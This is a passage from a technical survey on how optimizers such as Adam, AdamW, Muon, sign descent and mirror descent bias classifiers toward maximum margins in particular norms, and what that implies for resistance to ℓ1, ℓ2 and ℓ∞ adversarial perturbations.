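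Adam's steps therefore become gradient-like long before its classifier turns towards the ℓ2-optimal one. With a learning rate proportional to 1/tᵃ and a between 1/3 and 1, the steps change after a number of iterations proportional to ln(1/κ) raised to the power 1/(1 − a). The number of iterations needed to reach a fixed ℓ2 margin higher than that of any ℓ∞-optimal classifier grows as a power of 1/κ, though Fan and Szepesvári did not determine the power. The result assumes that no classifier is optimal in both norms, since otherwise no classifier could have a higher ℓ2 margin than every ℓ∞-optimal one.

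For example, suppose κ = 10⁻⁸, so ln(1/κ) is 18.4, and γ is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1/√t, the learning rates add up to 18.4 after about 8,500 steps, which is roughly when the steps become gradient-like. With 0.1/t, reaching the same sum takes about 10⁸⁰ steps, so no real training run would leave the sign-like phase.

Fan and Szepesvári checked the theory on eight artificial datasets, each with 64 points in 128 dimensions, using values of κ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ and a learning rate of 0.001/√t. At one point measured with the smallest κ, Adam's step, after rescaling by κ, differed from the gradient by only about 6% of the gradient's length. Even there, more than 83% of the ℓ2-margin gap between the best ℓ∞ classifier and the best ℓ2 classifier remained.

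This makes the κ = 0 result the better guide to ordinary training runs on separable data, even though the ℓ2 result is correct about the limit. But κ is adjustable, and if it is far larger than the gradients from the start, Adam behaves like gradient descent throughout. κ can also be shrunk during training. Fan and Szepesvári cite a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues in which, for a version of Adam without memory, how fast κ shrinks determines which of a continuum of classifiers training approaches in the limit.

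### Small batches

All of these results assume that every gradient covers the full training set, but in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. Gradient descent approaches the best ℓ2 margin at any batch size. Baek, Song and Yun proved in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that batch size can change Adam's limit. They studied the extreme case of one example per step, taken in a fixed cycle, with κ = 0.

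Write gᵢ for the gradient that example i contributes to one particular weight. With full batches, Adam divides the sum of the gᵢ by its own absolute value, leaving only a sign. With one example per step, the average of squares sees each gᵢ separately. When β₂ is close to 1, a full pass through the data moves the weight by an amount proportional to

$$-\,\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}} .$$

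If the examples' gradients gᵢ for a weight have different signs, they partly cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, so the weight moves less. The step now depends on the size of the summed gradient as well as its sign.

Baek, Song and Yun's counterexample uses data in which each example's coordinates all have the same absolute value, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all labeled +1. When Adam processes one example at a time, its denominator is the same for every weight, so the step follows the gradient's direction. They proved that per-example Adam approaches the best margin in the ℓ2 weight norm on such data if its loss goes to zero and its learning rate falls as 1/tᵃ, where 2/3 < a ≤ 1. Full-batch Adam on the same four points approaches the best margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm.

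The problem is small enough to solve by hand. Scaled so that the smallest score is 1, the best ℓ2 classifier has weights (19, 13, 11, 5)/48. The best ℓ∞ classifier isn't unique, but its largest weight is always 1/3. The distances from the boundary to the nearest training point are:

| | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One example per step | 1 | 1.85 | 2.53 |
| Full batch | 1 | 1.73 to 1.80 | 3 |

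Changing the batch size alone costs about 16% of the resistance to ℓ1 attacks and gains a little against ℓ2 attacks.

For general data, Baek, Song and Yun replaced per-example Adam with a simpler algorithm whose steps match the formula above. Assuming that the directions of its weights and steps both converge, and that the examples nearest the boundary are linearly independent, they showed that it maximizes the margin in a weighted Euclidean norm,

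$$\|w\|_M=\sqrt{\sum_k M_k\,w_k^2},\qquad M_k=\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2\,x_{i,k}^2}.$$

Here cᵢ is the influence of example i, which is nonzero only for the examples nearest the boundary. The influences and the classifier depend on each other, so Baek, Song and Yun computed them by alternating between the two. They have not proved that this always converges, but on 10 random points in 50 dimensions it correctly predicted the direction that per-example Adam reached, which was neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ maximum-margin direction.

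Such a classifier best resists attacks whose size is measured by √(Σ δₖ²/Mₖ), because this attack norm is dual to the classifier's weight norm. Under this measure, a change to a pixel counts for less if that pixel has large values in the examples near the boundary. People are unlikely to choose this threat model in advance, since its shape depends on the training data.

The ℓ∞ bias survives when only one example has any influence, because the sum of squares then has a single term, its square root is an absolute value, and the step is again a sign. Baek, Song and Yun built a dataset like this from four points, each with one large coordinate and three small ones, and per-example Adam reached the best ℓ∞ margin.

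Signum is more dependable because it averages gradients before taking the sign. It approaches the margin defined by the ℓ∞ weight norm at any batch size, provided the momentum parameter is high enough. With 100 batches per pass through the data, the proof requires a value above 0.9999 even in the most favourable case. But in a test with 10 examples, a value of 0.99, lower than the proof requires, worked for every batch size.

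The theory for general data covers only single-example batches and β₂ close to 1. Practical batches of a hundred or a thousand examples fall between single-example and full-batch training, and how closely they resemble either presumably depends on how much the gradient varies from batch to batch.

### AdamW and its limit on every weight

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

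$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} .$$

(The stability constant is again left out.) Suppose Adam's part of the update always pushes a weight upward by η. The decay pulls it back by ηλw, and the two balance when w = 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, turned this observation into a theorem. If full-batch AdamW converges, with β₁ ≤ β₂ and a learning rate that never increases but has an infinite sum, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

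$$\min_w L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_\infty\le \frac1\lambda .$$

For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss of a linear classifier, the KKT point minimizes the loss under the constraint. If the condition on β₁ and β₂ fails, AdamW can settle outside the allowed region, as it does in Xie and Li's example with β₁ > β₂.

The source of the constraint is easiest to see in sign descent with weight decay. Once the weights are inside the cube ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1/λ, each step moves them a fraction ηλ of the way towards the corner where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method for constrained optimization from 1956. Xie and Li proved that AdamW's average step is small enough that its weights obey the same bound in the limit.

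On separable data, larger weights can always lower the loss, so a linear classifier's weights will eventually reach the limit, however large that limit is. The previous section's calculation for vanishing penalties then applies with R = 1/λ. For n examples and the summed exponential loss, the constrained minimum has a margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm of at least γ − λ ln n. With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.01, the margin falls short of γ by at most 0.11.

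How weight decay is applied therefore affects robustness. As with sign descent, a small ℓ2 penalty in the loss overrides Adam's own bias, so a linear model trained to convergence is suited to resisting ℓ2 attacks. AdamW with a small λ converges to a classifier suited to resisting ℓ1 attacks. For plain gradient descent, the two ways of applying decay are equivalent.

Common values of λ are 0.01, PyTorch's default for AdamW, and 0.1, a frequent choice for language models. They limit each weight to 100 and 10, respectively. Most individual weights in trained networks are much smaller than that, so the bound probably rarely binds. When it doesn't bind, a KKT point is a point where the gradient of the original loss is zero, and the theorem doesn't imply a preference for one solution over another.

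Training time is another obstacle. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a weight that starts at zero and moves in the same direction at every step reaches only about 9.5 after 10,000 steps and 63 after 100,000.

Xie and Li tested the bound with much stronger decay, λ = 1 and λ = 2, by training a small two-layer language model for 12,800 passes through the data with full-batch gradients. The largest weight fell below the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5 when β₁ and β₂ were equal or were 0.9 and 0.95, but not when they were the default 0.9 and 0.999. Xie and Li's finite-time analysis explains this failure. When β₁ and β₂ differ, the bound is reliable only if ηλ is much smaller than 1 − β₂, and in the default runs ηλ was at least 0.003 while 1 − β₂ was 0.001. Ordinary values of λ usually satisfy this condition, but they also make the bound too loose to matter much.

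Xie and Li saw the same pattern when they halved the batch size. But they expect strong gradient noise to keep weights well below 1/λ in magnitude, because the noise increases Adam's denominator without increasing the average gradient in its numerator.

### Muon and the spectral norm

Adam treats a layer's weights as a long list of unrelated numbers. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats them as a matrix. Any gradient matrix G has a singular value decomposition

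$$G=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

in which the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the vᵢ are too, and the singular values σᵢ are positive. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most that it can stretch a vector.

Now take a step X of spectral norm at most 1 and ask how far it can lower the loss. To first order, the loss changes by

$$\langle G,X\rangle=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^{\top}Xv_i\;\ge\;-\sum_i\sigma_i ,$$

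because a matrix that stretches no vector cannot make any uᵢᵀXvᵢ smaller than −1. The step X = −UVᵀ reaches −1 in every term at once. So steepest descent in the spectral norm keeps the directions in G and sets all its singular values to 1, much as sign descent keeps the signs and sets all the sizes to 1. The sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, is the dual of the spectral norm.

Muon applies this operation to a running average of the gradients:

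$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)G_t,\qquad M_t=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\,UV^{\top}.$$

Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a series of matrix multiplications called Newton–Schulz iteration. The theory assumes an exact UVᵀ.

For a linear classifier with two classes and a single weight vector, Muon reduces to an existing method, normalized gradient descent with momentum. A vector is a matrix with one column, and its only singular value is its Euclidean length, so Muon's step is the averaged gradient scaled to length 1. Muon is therefore suited to resisting ℓ2 attacks in this case.

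With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one row of weights per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is then computed from the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. Gronich and Vardi report that Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that Muon maximizes the margin in the spectral weight norm on separable data in this setting. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis also showed that Adam without a stability constant still maximizes the ℓ∞ margin. Gronich and Vardi extend the results for both optimizers to certain homogeneous networks for two-class problems.

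The link to attacks is less exact with several classes. Under a perturbation δ, the gap between classes y and c changes by at most

$$\|w_y-w_c\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|W\|_{\mathrm{sp}}\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

where ‖W‖sp is the spectral norm of the full weight matrix. An ℓ2 attack smaller than the spectral margin divided by √2 therefore cannot change the label of any training example. But maximizing this guarantee is not the same as maximizing the true ℓ2 distance, which depends on the differences between pairs of rows. Muon protects against ℓ2 attacks here, but some other classifier may protect better.

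*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves a counterpart to the AdamW theorem for Muon with weight decay. The limit is a KKT point of the loss under the constraint ‖W‖sp ≤ 1/λ, so the bound applies to every singular value instead of every weight. If the weights start outside the bound, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ.

Unlike Xie and Li, Chen and colleagues do not assume convergence, and their result covers noisy gradients. They require learning rates with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. They also assume that the loss attains its minimum, which the logistic loss on separable data never does. That assumption may be stronger than the argument needs, but as stated the theorem doesn't cover the separable classifiers discussed here.

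### The attacks these limits suit, and how soon training gets there

For linear classifiers on separable data, the results translate into attacks as follows.

| Training method | Weight norm | Attack best resisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, full batch, κ = 0 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| Adam, full batch, fixed κ > 0, after extremely long training | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Adam, one example per step, κ = 0, β₂ near 1 | weighted ℓ2, set by the data | weighted ℓ2 |
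| AdamW, full batch, small λ | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| Muon, two classes | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Muon, several classes | spectral | ℓ2, by a guarantee that may not be the best possible |

In general, none of these methods approaches the best margin in the ℓ1 weight norm, so none is matched to ℓ∞ attacks.

Real training also stops well short of these limits. With a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the guarantee from Zhang and colleagues requires 10,000 times as many steps to make the gap to the limit ten times smaller. It also weakens in proportion to the number of weights, so it is about 60 times weaker for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values than in their 50-dimensional test. These are worst cases, and the margins in their experiments often converged faster.

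Practical schedules usually bring the learning rate down to nearly zero by a planned last step, so the sum of the learning rates is finite and the weights can move only a limited distance. For example, exact sign descent with an average learning rate of 0.0005 has a total length T of 50 after 100,000 steps. If it starts from zero weights, with 50,000 examples and γ = 1, the guarantee from the inequality behind the margin theorem is at most (50 − ln 50,000)/50, or 78%, of the best margin, before any correction for curvature. After 10,000 steps T is only 5, less than ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

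## How a network's parameterization changes the result

In a linear classifier, the optimizer directly adjusts the weights that an attacker exploits. In a network with several layers, the optimizer still favours a large margin in its own norm, but that norm covers the parameters of all layers, while an attacker exploits only how the output changes with the input. The same optimizer can therefore reach classifiers that resist different attacks, depending on how the network parameterizes the same set of functions.

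### Margins in parameter space

Take a classifier with one pixel and two layers, f(x) = uvx. With u = v = 1 it computes f(x) = x, and with u = 10 and v = 0.1 it computes the same thing. Every input is equally far from the boundary in both cases. But the squared ℓ2 norm of the parameters is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so the margin differs by a factor of 50. (Training tends to remove this particular ambiguity. Gradient descent with tiny steps changes u² and v² by equal amounts, so their ratio approaches 1 as both grow.)

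The theory mostly concerns homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by cᴰ when all their parameters θ are multiplied by c. A fully connected network with D layers has this property if it has no constant offsets and uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its margin is

$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^D}.$$

For a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, we can work out how much this margin implies about attacks. Let unit j have input weights wⱼ and output weight uⱼ. A perturbation δ changes the unit's value by at most |wⱼ·δ|, so it changes the output by at most the sum of |uⱼ||wⱼ·δ| over all units. If no parameter is larger than B, for example, an ℓ1 perturbation of size ε moves each unit by at most Bε and the output by at most kB²ε. Similar bounds hold for the other norms:

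| Optimizer | Norm in the margin γ | Distance from any training image to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | at least 2γ in ℓ2 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | at least γ/k in ℓ1 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | at least 4γ in ℓ∞ |
| Muon | largest spectral norm of any layer | at least γ in ℓ2 |

(The factor 1/k is less harmful than it looks, because k units can also produce an output k times larger without a larger weight.)

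Each optimizer is still paired with an attack, but the pairing gives only a lower bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. The true distance can be much greater, since only some hidden units respond to a given image and their contributions can cancel. An optimizer that maximizes γ maximizes the bound, but another network with a smaller bound may have a larger true distance.

### Margin theorems for homogeneous networks

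*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) analyzes gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Once the exponential loss L, summed over the training examples, falls below 1, every example has a positive score, so the network classifies all of them correctly. The paper proves that from then on a smoothed margin, log(1/L)/‖θ‖₂ᴰ, never decreases, and that it approaches the ordinary margin as the parameters grow.

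In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis and colleagues extended this to steepest descent in any norm, with a simpler proof. Let the parameters move at unit speed, so that the loss falls at the rate ‖g‖\* and ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most 1. For a homogeneous network, −g·θ equals D times the sum of each example's loss multiplied by its score. No score is below log(1/L), and −g·θ cannot exceed ‖g‖\*‖θ‖, so

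$$\|g\|_*\;\ge\;\frac{D\,L\,\log(1/L)}{\|\theta\|}.$$

Dividing by L log(1/L) shows that log(1/L) grows at a relative rate of at least D/‖θ‖. Since ‖θ‖ᴰ grows at a relative rate of at most D/‖θ‖, the ratio log(1/L)/‖θ‖ᴰ cannot fall.

A margin that keeps rising could still level off well below the best one. Lyu and Li's second result describes the limit: any direction that the parameters approach is the direction of a KKT point of

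$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

At a KKT point, a weighted sum of the gradients of the worst-fitting examples' scores balances the gradient (or subgradient) of the norm. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, so every KKT point has the best margin. For a network, a KKT point may not have the best margin even among nearby solutions, as Vardi and colleagues showed in 2022 with examples for the ℓ2 norm. *Flavors of Margin* proves that training leads to KKT points. The version published at ICLR in 2025 covered only norms whose square is smooth, which left out sign descent and coordinate descent, but the later version covers both.

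Convergence is as slow as for linear classifiers. Under gradient descent, the parameter norm grows only as (log t)^(1/D). Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data. With a fixed learning rate, the margin reached about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The networks' ℓ2 robustness on both training and test images also improved noticeably after longer training.

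Tsilivis and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data labelled by a small "teacher" network with few non-zero weights. Over 20 random seeds, gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent each ended with the largest margin in its own norm, and smaller starting weights led to larger margins. On a pair of MNIST digits, Adam with its default stability constant first raised the margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm, as sign descent did. Only later did that margin begin to fall while the margin in the ℓ2 weight norm rose. This second phase began once the loss was below 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing. The two phases that Fan and Szepesvári described for linear classifiers therefore also occur in a small network, and an ordinary training run would probably stop during the first.

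### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Gronich and Vardi proved that steepest descent with momentum also tends towards KKT points of the margin problem for its own norm. Muon is a special case, and when it trains every layer of a network, its norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. Adam without a stability constant tends towards KKT points of the ℓ∞ margin problem if β₁ ≤ β₂.

In practice many people use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters u. The norm is then

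$$\|\theta\|=\max\Big\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\,\max_k\|W_k\|_{\mathrm{sp}},\;\|u\|_\infty\Big\},$$

where η_A and η_M are the base learning rates of Adam and Muon. The ratio of two learning rates, which people usually tune for speed, therefore also helps determine the margin.

These theorems need stronger assumptions than those for plain steepest descent:

- The network must be smooth in its parameters. Squared ReLU, max(0, z)², satisfies this, but ordinary ReLU has a kink at zero.
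- Steps are infinitesimal, and every gradient covers the full training set.
- The learning rate must have an infinite sum but fall faster than t^(1/D − 1), and for Adam it must never increase.
- The direction of the parameters must converge to one with a positive margin. Gronich and Vardi assume this and do not prove it.

The condition on the learning rate keeps the averaged gradient close to the current one. In a D-layer network, scores grow as ‖θ‖ᴰ, so the logarithm of the gradient changes at a rate of roughly η‖θ‖^(D−1). When this rate is near zero, the gradient hardly changes over the period that momentum averages. If η = t⁻ᵃ with a < 1, the norm grows at most as t^(1−a), and the rate is at most about t^(D−1−aD). This bound tends to zero when a is above 1 − 1/D, which is 1/2 for two layers and 3/4 for four. Deeper networks therefore need a faster decay, although 1/t is fast enough for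 any depth above one.

Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to distinguish even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, with ten random seeds per setting. They used a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8), set Adam's stability constant to a negligible 10⁻²⁰, and stopped when the logistic loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent ended with the largest margin in the ℓ2 weight norm, Signum and Adam in the ℓ∞ weight norm, and Muon in the spectral norm. Signum's ℓ∞ margin was larger than Adam's, which makes sense because Signum follows sign descent more closely. The direction of the parameters changed little in the second half of training, when its cosine similarity to the final direction stayed above 0.99.

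The ranking was the same with ordinary ReLU, even though a condition that would extend the proof to ReLU appeared to fail in those runs. The ranking also held for a four-layer ReLU network, with one convolutional layer, that classified 4,096 CIFAR-10 images as cats or aeroplanes. This is good evidence that the choice of optimizer determines which parameter margin ends up largest in small networks trained to a very low loss.

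Gronich and Vardi ran no attacks and list adversarial robustness as an open question, so this result is not evidence about attacks. Their lay summary for the ICML conference explains that with a large margin, small changes to the input don't flip the decision. For a network, the theorems establish this only through lower bounds like the ones above.

### The norm that a parameterization puts on a linear classifier

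The effect of layers is easier to state exactly for linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. Their output is still w·x for some vector w, so the distance formula still applies to w. But the layers change how large the parameters must be to produce a given w. An optimizer that keeps its parameter norm small favours a w that small parameters can produce.

A diagonal linear network is a linear classifier whose weight vector w is the entry-by-entry product u⊙v. It can represent exactly the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model. For any two numbers a and b, a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. The smallest value of ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² that produces w is therefore 2‖w‖₁, so keeping the ℓ2 norm of the factors small keeps the ℓ1 norm of w small.

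Factoring each weight as wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ has no comparable effect on sign descent. If no entry of u or v exceeds B in absolute value, then |wⱼ| = |uⱼ||vⱼ| ≤ B². Conversely, any w with ‖w‖∞ ≤ B² can be factored with entries no larger than B, by giving both uⱼ and vⱼ the size √|wⱼ|. Bounding the largest factor is therefore equivalent to bounding the largest weight, so sign descent is still suited to resisting ℓ1 attacks.

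Similar calculations give the rest of this table, which lists the quantity that each optimizer favours keeping small in w:

| How the network writes w | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Coordinate descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖∞ | ‖w‖₁ |
| Two fully connected layers | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖∞ | ‖w‖₁ |
| Diagonal network | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖∞ | Σ √\|wⱼ\| |

Adding a fully connected layer does not change any of the three entries, but restricting the layers to be diagonal changes two of them. Coordinate descent on a diagonal network favours weights with a small Σ√|wⱼ|. This quantity favours sparse weights more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does, so it no longer matches ℓ∞ attacks exactly. The same happens with gradient descent if the diagonal network has D > 2 layers, where the favoured quantity is Σ|wⱼ|^(2/D).

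For Muon, the result depends on whether the software stores the factors u and v as vectors or as diagonal matrices, even though the network computes the same function either way. If they are vectors, Muon limits their Euclidean lengths. Since ‖w‖₁ ≤ ‖u‖₂‖v‖₂, this favours a small ℓ1 norm, which helps against ℓ∞ attacks. If they are diagonal matrices, their spectral norms are their largest absolute entries, so Muon favours a small ℓ∞ norm, which helps against ℓ1 attacks.

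Convolutional layers produce another norm. A circular convolution, which wraps around at the edges, multiplies Fourier coefficients entry by entry, so a two-layer linear convolutional network is a diagonal network in frequency space. Faghri and colleagues used a theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues to show that gradient descent on such a network is biased towards a w whose Fourier coefficients have a small ℓ1 norm. For almost all separable datasets, and under conditions on step size and convergence, the classifier is therefore maximally robust to perturbations bounded in every frequency. To fool it on a training image, an attacker must change at least one frequency by more than the bound ε. In an image with d pixels, a perturbation δ changes each frequency by at most ‖δ‖₁/√d, so ℓ1 attacks smaller than √d·ε also fail. In tests on synthetic data, the network approached this limit slowly. The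 theorem also assumes filters as wide as the whole input, whereas practical networks use small ones.

### Starting size and training time

The cost argument shows which solution is best for gradient descent on a diagonal network, but a KKT theorem alone doesn't prove that training reaches it. For two layers the dynamics are simple enough to solve. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, write the network as w = u² − v², entry by entry, which allows weights of either sign and lets w start at zero. (Tsilivis and colleagues also use this form for adversarial training in *The Price of Implicit Bias*.)

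Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and start every entry of u and v at α > 0. By the chain rule, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps follows

$$\dot u=-2\,g\,u,\qquad \dot v=2\,g\,v .$$

Writing s = −∫g dt for the accumulated negative gradient gives u = αe^(2s) and v = αe^(−2s), so

$$w=u^2-v^2=2\alpha^2\sinh(4s),\qquad \sinh z=\tfrac12(e^z-e^{-z}).$$

Gradient descent run directly on w, starting from zero, would give w = s. In the diagonal network, w is instead an exponentially growing function of the accumulated gradient.

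On separable data, s is a sum of the examples yᵢxᵢ with positive coefficients, and almost all of it eventually comes from the examples with the smallest scores. As s grows, the weights in w where |sⱼ| is largest outgrow the others by an ever larger factor. If the direction of w converges, its limit has non-zero weights only where |sⱼ| is largest, with the same signs as sⱼ. After rescaling, this is the first-order condition for the smallest ‖w‖₁ among classifiers that give every example a score of at least 1. Because that problem is convex, any classifier that meets the condition is optimal. Gradient descent therefore reaches the classifier suited to ℓ∞ attacks without coordinate descent, even though it updates every parameter at every step.

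How soon this happens depends on α. For the same two training points, (3, 1) with label +1 and (−3, −1) with label −1, s always points along (3, 1), so we can compute the classifier at any moment. The table shows the classifier when both scores have reached 10, with the weights rescaled to give a score of 1.

| Starting size α | Weights | ℓ∞ distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | (0.300, 0.100) | 2.50 |
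| 1 | (0.306, 0.083) | 2.57 |
| 0.1 | (0.331, 0.007) | 2.96 |
| 0.01 | (0.333, 0.000) | 3.00 |

A large α gives the gradient-descent classifier, and a small one gives the coordinate-descent classifier. The result depends only on the score divided by α², so training longer can have the same effect as starting with a smaller α, but it takes far more training. Starting from α = 1, the network matches the third row when the score reaches 1,000. The loss on each example is then e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent.

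In regression under the squared loss, extra training doesn't help at all, because the weights stop at a finite exact fit. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if the network fits the data exactly, the weights it reaches minimize

$$Q_\alpha(w)=\alpha^2\sum_j q\!\left(\frac{w_j}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=\int_0^z \operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{r}{2}\,dr .$$

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α yields the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and the fit approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm as α goes to zero.

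The small-α limit is harder to approach than the large-α limit. Suppose there are 100 weights and the smallest possible ℓ1 norm is 10. To guarantee an ℓ1 norm within 50% of that minimum, the theorem requires α to be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹, whereas an α of about 12 is enough to bring the squared ℓ2 norm within 50% of its own minimum. Differences in size among the initial entries affect the result for large α but not in the limit of small α.

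A small start also slows training. Zero is a saddle point where each factor's gradient is proportional to the product of the other factors, so all of them move slowly at first. With two equal factors and a constant gradient, the time to grow from 0.001 to 1 is proportional to ln 1,000 ≈ 7. With three factors, it is proportional to about 1,000. However, Woodworth and colleagues found that deeper diagonal networks enter the ℓ1 regime at larger values of α, so they don't need to start as small. They saw a qualitatively similar dependence on starting size in deep ReLU networks. A network that starts with large parameters barely changes its internal features during training, so it behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and the margin theorems may describe it only after an impractically long time.

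### Adam and weight decay on diagonal networks

Sign descent escapes from small starting values much faster than gradient descent, because its step doesn't shrink with the gradient. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, demonstrated this by training a three-layer diagonal network on a regression problem with 300 examples and 100 features, where gradient descent with a small learning rate took far longer to reach the solution.

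They also argue that the margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm does not capture an effect of depth. They trained diagonal networks with Adam on 80 examples labelled by a sparse linear rule, and the deeper networks recovered the sparse weights. Depth might do this without affecting the bound on the largest weight. If every factor of wⱼ has size a in a network of depth D, then |wⱼ| = aᴰ. A coordinate whose factors are half the largest size therefore has a weight one quarter of the largest at depth 2, and about one thousandth at depth 10. When several classifiers tie for the best ℓ∞ margin, or training stops before the limit, this amplification can favour a sparser one. Sparsity gives some reason to expect better resistance to ℓ∞ attacks but does not guarantee it, and the experiment measured sparsity rather than robustness.

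An explicit penalty is a more reliable way to match Adam to ℓ∞ attacks. Adding λ(‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂²) to the loss is equivalent to adding 2λ‖w‖₁, because u² + v² ≥ 2|uv|. Jacobs and colleagues cite a theorem that the local minima of the two problems correspond, so replacing one penalty with the other doesn't create bad local minima. On separable data, the best solution for a small λ is therefore suited to resisting ℓ∞ attacks, whichever optimizer finds it. Penalizing the factors also avoids the points where a direct ℓ1 penalty isn't differentiable.

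AdamW's weight decay has a different effect. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that, for sign descent on a two-layer diagonal network, decay applied outside the loss acts like a penalty on Σ|wⱼ|^(3/2). The penalty approaches ℓ1 only as the number of layers goes to infinity. They tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with each weight written as a product of several factors. AdamW made the weights sparser only when there were many factors and the decay was strong.

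### Mirror descent

The formula for the diagonal network can be rearranged as arcsinh(w/2α²) = −4∫g dt. The network in effect subtracts gradients from a transformed copy of w. This is mirror descent, an older method that does the same thing without extra parameters. One picks a convex function ψ, called the potential, and updates its gradient:

$$\nabla\psi(w_{t+1})=\nabla\psi(w_t)-\eta\,g_t .$$

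*Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) derives the correspondence between gradient descent on the factors and mirror descent for w = u⊙v with infinitesimal steps. For finite steps, *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) treats gradient descent on the factors as mirror descent with a small perturbation.

Choosing the potential directly gives finer control over the norm. With ψ(w) = (1/p)Σ|wⱼ|ᵖ and p > 1, the transformed weight is sign(wⱼ)|wⱼ|^(p−1). Each step subtracts the gradient from the transformed weight and then transforms the result back. This takes almost the same compute as gradient descent, which is the case p = 2. On separable data, the transformed weights accumulate a positive combination of the worst-fitting examples. If the direction of w converges and the loss tends to zero, the limiting direction satisfies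 the first-order condition for minimizing ‖w‖ₚ at a fixed margin, so it has the largest margin relative to the ℓp norm of the weights.

Setting p to exactly 1 isn't possible, but a value slightly above 1 comes close to matching ℓ∞ attacks. With d weights, the resulting classifier's ℓ∞ distance is within a factor of d^(1−1/p) of the best possible. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, that factor is 55 at p = 2, about 2.1 at p = 1.1 and 1.08 at p = 1.01. However, transforming back to w raises a number to the power 1/(p − 1), which is 10 at p = 1.1 and 100 at p = 1.01, so small changes to the transformed weights can produce very large changes in w.

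The bias of mirror descent is also known for the squared loss, unlike that of steepest descent in most norms. If mirror descent with infinitesimal steps converges to an exact fit, it reaches the exact fit closest to the starting point, as measured by a distance derived from ψ. Starting from zero with the potential above, this is the exact fit with the smallest ℓp norm.

In a network with several layers, the potential applies to the parameters, so, as before, choosing a norm on θ does not amount to choosing that norm on the function. The choice of potential can even have no effect on the implicit bias. For regression with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (2024) proves that mirror descent with infinitesimal steps has the same implicit bias as gradient descent. This is probably because each parameter of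 a very wide network hardly moves, and over such short distances any smooth potential is close to the quadratic one that gives gradient descent.

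## When a matched norm helps or hurts accuracy on new data

A model with a large margin on its training images can still mislabel new ones, even without an attack. The data determine whether a matched optimizer raises robust accuracy on new images and how much it lowers standard accuracy.

### The no-trade-off claim

Faghri and colleagues argue that a suitable optimizer gives a linear model guaranteed robustness without the extra computation and loss of accuracy that come with adversarial training.

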